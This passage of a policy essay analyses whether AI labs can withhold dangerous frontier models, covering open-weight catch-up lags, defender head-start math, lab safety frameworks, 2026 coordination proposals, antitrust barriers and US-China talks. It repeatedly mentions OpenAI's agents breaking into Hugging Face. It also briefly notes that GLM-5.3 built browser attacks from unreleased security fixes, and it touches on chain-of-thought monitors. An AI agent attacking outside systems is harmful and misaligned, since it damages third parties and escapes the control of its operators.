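Comparing lags doesn't help much in measuring the effect of withholding either. GLM-5.2 took four months to match the generally available Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, and GLM-5.3 took a little under five to come close to the withheld Mythos Preview. The extra three weeks could be the effect of withholding, but Mythos Preview was a bigger advance, which would normally take longer to match. Open-weight developers may also have been speeding up, which would hide some of the effect.

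Withholding also shortens the published lags, because Epoch and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can use. Suppose a lab finishes a model on January 1 and an open-weight developer matches it on July 1. The measured lag is six months if the lab sold its model immediately, but only three if it waited until April 1, even though the open-weight developer was no faster. A falling lag could therefore mean that open-weight developers are catching up or that labs are withholding more.

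Withholding a model seems likely to slow copying until another lab sells a comparable one, and to do much less after that. For about two weeks, no other lab sold a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

The rival lag also determines whether defenders get a long enough head start. In Commey's model of withholding, described earlier, skilled adversaries and ordinary defenders can find substitutes for a withheld model at different rates, and withholding favors whichever group finds them faster.

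Commey illustrates this with an example in which adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.7, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After a year, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Immediate release would have given both groups the model for certain, raising the adversary's chance by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. On this measure, withholding the model reduces defenders' access more than that of the adversaries it is meant to stop.

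A lab can respond by giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. These defenders benefit only if they put protections in place before an adversary gets a substitute and before the lab releases the model publicly. Let μ be the average number of times a year the defenders could complete this work, λ the average number of times a year the adversary could obtain a substitute, and τ the number of years until public release.

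The chance that the defenders finish at about time t is proportional to μe^(−μt). The chance that the adversary still has no substitute by then is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results for every moment until public release:

> Chance of success = ∫ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt, from 0 to τ = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders beat the adversary if the lab never releases the model. The second is the chance that either of them finishes before the public release.

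If the defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the lab releases the model after six months (τ = 0.5), the defenders have a 52 percent chance of success with Commey's rate for adversaries. That chance falls to 37 percent if adversaries can wait for an open-weight model and the wait averages four months (λ = 3).

| Adversary's average wait | Six-month head start | One-year head start | Six months, defenders twice as fast |
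|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 52% | 64% | 74% |
| 4 months (λ = 3) | 37% | 40% | 55% |

When open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, doubling defenders' head start achieves almost nothing, because the adversary will probably have a substitute before the extra time begins. Helping defenders work faster achieves much more, so a lab in this position would do better to pay engineers to install fixes than to give up another six months of sales.

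The formula assumes that an adversary is as likely to get a substitute in the first month as in any later month. If a substitute takes four months on average, the chance of getting one in the first month is 22 percent, which seems too high for open-weight developers because they have to train a model first. If a substitute always took exactly four months, the defenders' chance would be 49 percent instead of 37.

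Other assumptions make the result look better than it should. Commey assumes that none of the selected defenders leak the model and that all their fixes work. Commey also treats the whole effort as a single job that is either finished or not, but some organizations install a fix in a day and others take years. A substitute is likewise treated as either adequate or useless, but GLM-5.3 was good at finding flaws and less good at exploiting them.

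Some evidence suggests that the Glasswing partners used their time to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000. The post quoted by Mediafax describes a study in which 13 partner companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than before, relative to 267 Chinese technology companies without access. The increase was only about 40 percent relative to 26 large companies from elsewhere, which are probably a fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the partners, and they may have been about to find more flaws anyway.

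Publishing a security fix can also help an attacker who has a capable open-weight model. In a controlled experiment reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to identify the underlying flaws, then built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

Commey argues that labs should not always release their models to everyone just because adversaries can find substitutes quickly. One reason is that casual abusers rarely have a substitute, so release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defense. With the rates above, release adds more to the adversary's abilities than to the defender's if the model is over about 1.3 times as useful to the adversary as it is to the defender.

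Quick access to a free model also doesn't guarantee quick protection, because a defender such as a hospital needs people who can use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

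Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they aren't probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32 percent of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 8 percent with a narrower range.

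### Half the text, a third of the money

Open-weight models also affect what a lab can earn while it withholds its best model, because customers can switch to them at any time. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models, open-weight models processed 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie. Even so, Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money customers spent on the platform.

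Both can be true because Anthropic charges much more for the same amount of text. The following prices and volumes are invented.

| Models | Text handled | Price per million tokens | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 55 million tokens | $1 | $55 | 14% |
| Anthropic's | 25 million tokens | $10 | $250 | 65% |
| Other closed models | 20 million tokens | $4 | $80 | 21% |

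Developers probably send simple, repetitive work to cheap models and pay more for work where mistakes are serious. Losing the simple work doesn't reduce a lab's revenue much.

A lab's share of the text can also fall while the amount it handles grows. Suppose Vercel handled 100 million tokens in April and 300 million in August, and the open-weight share rose from 13 to 52 percent. Closed models would have gone from 87 million tokens to 144 million, an increase of about two thirds. Much of the open-weight models' growth could have come from uses that weren't worth paying for at Anthropic's prices.

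The figures come from one platform, whose customers can switch models unusually easily. They don't cover Anthropic's subscriptions or its large direct contracts. They also don't show whether withholding Mythos Preview drove anyone away, because open-weight models improved a great deal between April and August and Anthropic had Fable 5 on sale for part of that time.

Open-weight models are now good enough to compete for more valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

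The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or about 15 percent a month, TechCentral.ie reports. If the trend continued, a lab that withheld a model for six months could charge only about 38 percent of the original price for the same performance. Its profit would fall by less, because the cost of running a model falls too. A Morningstar analyst also expects total spending to hold up even if prices fall by 90 percent, provided usage keeps growing at its current pace.

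A lab's release schedule determines how much of this pressure it faces. Suppose it releases a better model every three months and open-weight developers match each one after four. The lab then always has a model that customers can't get elsewhere for less. If it skips one release, its best model will be six months old before the next one arrives, and customers will have a cheaper equivalent for the last two of those months. If open-weight developers need only two months, as they did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, customers have a cheaper equivalent for one month even when the lab keeps to its schedule, and for four months when it skips a release.

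## Attempts at joint restraint in 2025 and 2026

A lab that skips a release loses fewer customers if its rivals skip one too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take rivals' behavior into account in their safety rules. In late 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on every frontier lab. By early December, six American companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, but they hadn't agreed on which models they could train or sell.

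### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, sorts dangerous models into two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before release at both levels, and also during development for Critical models. OpenAI can lower these requirements if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

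The clause concerns safeguards, but it also affects timing, because a lab can release a model sooner if the required safeguards are less strict. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group, which considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions above don't apply to that judgment.

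OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier, but Fortune (2025) reported that it drew immediate criticism. One problem is that reasoning that is sound for each lab can still fail for the group. Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous model, and five others then relax their safeguards, each adding 2 percent to the overall risk. Together they add 10 percent, even though each can honestly call its own contribution small.

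Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, when it adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

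Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, in which case it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when every competitor at the same level can make such an argument and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions.

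That leaves out the hardest case, in which a close competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it doesn't promise to. The two commitments also cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. They don't cover a model that is only very good at hacking, like Mythos Preview.

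Google DeepMind keeps the most discretion. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them before it releases a model that people could seriously misuse. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few protections. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce such a judgment or to stay more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind once warned that whether it adopted the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. The current overview omits that warning, but the company still argues that some precautions protect society only if everyone takes them. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

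### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It argued that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the new policy defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were binding. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, a critic called the change "massive" and replied that if the commitment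 had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

The critics are right that a promise loses much of its value if a company withdraws it before keeping it becomes expensive. Still, a conditional promise could do more for joint withholding than an unconditional one. A rival that knows Anthropic will pause whatever happens can keep selling and take Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic will pause only when its rivals are careful, they have some reason to be careful, at least if they value joint restraint as highly as the labs in the second column of the earlier payoff table do. But this works only if each lab can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that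 it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

### Proposals for the whole industry

The proposals of 2026 tried to fill that gap in different ways.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nothing directly | Nobody | Everyone |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges | Nothing directly | Outside researchers | Other labs |
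| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies, voluntarily | No set level of capability | An outside auditor | Foreign labs and some American ones |
| Common perplexity limits, November 22 | Nobody yet | Training | Undecided | Any lab that doesn't agree |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 30 | Anthropic | Internal use | Its embedded evaluators, in principle | Other labs |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 30 | US frontier companies | Training, internal use and release | Government agencies or licensed testers | Smaller companies and foreign labs |

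Only the proposed law would directly limit which models a lab can sell.

The title of the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, became the debate's slogan. Amodei linked to the letter in September, when he called on labs to slow the growth of their models' abilities. In June, he had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

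In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. He wanted labs to keep training models but to take long enough to make each one safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

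His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

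OpenAI soon matched that commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right" but didn't endorse any specific policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Embedded evaluators could make later agreements easier to keep, though they can't stop a release, because a lab can hide a model it uses internally from its rivals more easily than from researchers who work in its offices. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October.

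The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions how independent such evaluators are. It reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The funding link doesn't show that METR's findings are biased. But a firm that earns $200 million a year from a lab has an obvious reason to please it, and rivals may not trust the firm's reports enough to give up sales based on them.

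### Dissent and the White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Meta's decision to delay a model on its own doesn't show that every company would do so when a rival was about to take its customers.

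President Trump objected more strongly. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that within three days of Amodei's essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also argued that whoever wins in AI wins overall, which gives the leader little reason to hold back.

Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported. On the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord is compatible with that promise because a company can pass an audit of its controls and still release models as fast as it likes.

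Other critics wanted outsiders to have more control over the labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative argued that the plan would create a cartel, because established companies can afford the cost of regulation and newcomers can't.

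But a common limit on capability would also end the leader's technical advantage over existing rivals, even if startups also found it harder to overtake the leader. The leader would reach the limit first and have to wait there while the others caught up.

### A limit on perplexity

On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs set such a limit by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers had used the same measure to compare copies of GPT-2. OpenAI published its internal scores as a first step, although this let competitors see how its models compared with theirs.

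OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower score is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives these levels:

| OpenAI's log-perplexity score | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
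| About 0.76 | A model began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.69 lowers that number to 2.0. Pachocki is cautious about the next range because, he stressed, nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

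Under his plan, labs would agree not to train past a first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The labs would then set further limits the same way. He warned that AI could produce a rush of advances in training as soon as 2027.

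Sam Altman supported the proposal, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). But Pachocki didn't say exactly what the milestone was, how labs would measure it or who would verify it. He also didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

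PYMNTS also reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. One reason is that labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one lab splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. The labs could solve this by using the same test passages and measuring the loss per character. They would also have to keep the passages secret, since a lab could improve its score by training on them.

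Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The larger problem for withholding is that a model can become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text. A limit on the base model's perplexity would have treated GLM-5.3 and the weaker GLM-5.2 as equally dangerous, since, according to Z.ai, they share a base model. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, which may matter more.

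The main advantage of his plan is that a lab can measure perplexity during training, before it has paid for the whole run and before customers and investors expect a product. Stopping at that point is easier than withholding a model that is ready to sell.

### Anthropic's speed limit and the proposed law

Amodei went further on November 30, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed a law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds that labs couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't suggest specific thresholds. The law would cover only frontier companies, and states could impose stricter rules.

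He also wanted labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. For a lab that finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait takes up about 15 percent of the time between models. A 90-day wait would leave almost no time for a model to help build its immediate successor.

Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this "very substantial" because US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the news. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is limited evidence.

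Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. This would be a clear case of a company withholding models alone, and could cost much more than the training delay. But Freedom Bunker's account is openly hostile, and Amodei's announcement of the essay mentions only the training delay, so the claim needs better confirmation.

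Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argued that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but said that at other times it doesn't.

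The proposed law has opponents on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that Amodei's plan for controlling AI included no way to control the officials who could shut it down. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico writes that a law may have a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but that Trump could veto it.

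### Why labs can't simply agree to wait

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver so that labs can agree to limit the rate of progress.

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A lab can withhold a model on its own, and two labs can do so at the same time if each decides independently. But if they agree that neither will sell models above a certain level, a court could treat this as competitors restricting output. Courts usually condemn plain agreements of that kind without considering whether they had benefits. The government can bring criminal charges, and customers who prove losses can claim three times the amount.

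Safety is a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and it is up to Congress to make exceptions.

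European regulators have punished companies for jointly holding back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The labs would be withholding something they considered dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back technology that would have reduced harm. A court might accept that distinction, but relying on it would be a considerable risk for a lab.

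Two labs that pledge to let in evaluators should face little antitrust risk, because they aren't agreeing to sell less. A joint promise not to train beyond a given perplexity is riskier, because it would restrict competition to build better products. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less official advice on what the law allows.

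A statute would solve most of the problem. If Congress barred every lab from releasing models above a certain level, the labs wouldn't need an agreement. Congress could also exempt an agreement between them from antitrust law. Companies can lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit joint lobbying.

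An informal government request offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials couldn't grant immunity without authority from Congress. Trump's signature on the accord probably wouldn't protect the companies if they later agreed on release dates.

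The Defense Production Act offers a more formal route. If the president finds a possible direct threat to national defense, the government can organize a voluntary agreement between companies. Companies that follow the Act's procedures and stay within the agreement then have a defense against antitrust claims. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue.

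A standards body could help labs settle technical questions, such as how to test whether a model can break into a network. Courts normally weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. But companies can still be liable for how they influence a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a steel conduit maker to be held liable after it and its allies packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. Labs would face less legal risk if they agreed on a test through an open process and left a regulator to decide what happens to a model that fails it.

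### A rule that stops at the border

Even a perfect US law would not stop Chinese developers from releasing open-weight models, but it could delay the sale of a substitute. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while Z.ai took almost five months to release the weights of GLM-5.3. If every US lab had faced the same restriction as Anthropic, defenders might have had months instead of weeks before a substitute was available.

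Slowing training would also gain only limited time. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and a law halves their speed, while Chinese labs continue as before. After a year, the Americans have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is gone and the Americans have gained six months for safety work. If they slow by only a quarter, their lead lasts two years, but they still gain only six months. As long as Chinese labs keep their speed, American labs can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind.

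Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. Even 12 months is only the low end of the extra year or two he hopes for. By another measure, the lead was just 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released.

The calculation changes if Chinese labs depend on American models for part of their progress. If having fewer new models to distill slowed them by a quarter, the six-month lead in the first example would last two years instead of one, and American labs would gain a full year. This helps explain why Amodei combines his call for restraint with chip export controls and measures against distillation.

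Better precautions at American labs reduce the danger from their own agents, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, even if no foreign lab takes the same precautions. But American labs would lose sales once a foreign model was good enough for their customers. A law could stop US companies from offering that model, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

### Talks with China

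The United States and China have begun talks about AI but have not begun to limit it. On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

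The Chinese reaction to Amodei's plan was hostile. In a passage Alberto quotes, the state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei is asking China to cooperate while supporting chip controls to keep it behind.

He proposed four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, The New Indian Express reports. The newspaper's columnist applied a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two countries. In the model, the trailing country may speed up when the leader pauses, and it stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more for an agreement than tighter export controls.

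The columnist also compared checking an agreement with checking the nuclear test ban of 1963. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect. From outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

By that logic, an agreement on publishing weights would be the easiest to check, because anyone can see when a developer has published them and can test the model. Z.ai has already delayed one set of weights for two weeks on safety grounds. But a ban on publishing dangerous weights would take away Chinese developers' main way of winning foreign users, while American labs could keep selling guarded access to similar models. China would probably want something in return, and Amodei would deny it the chips it wants most.
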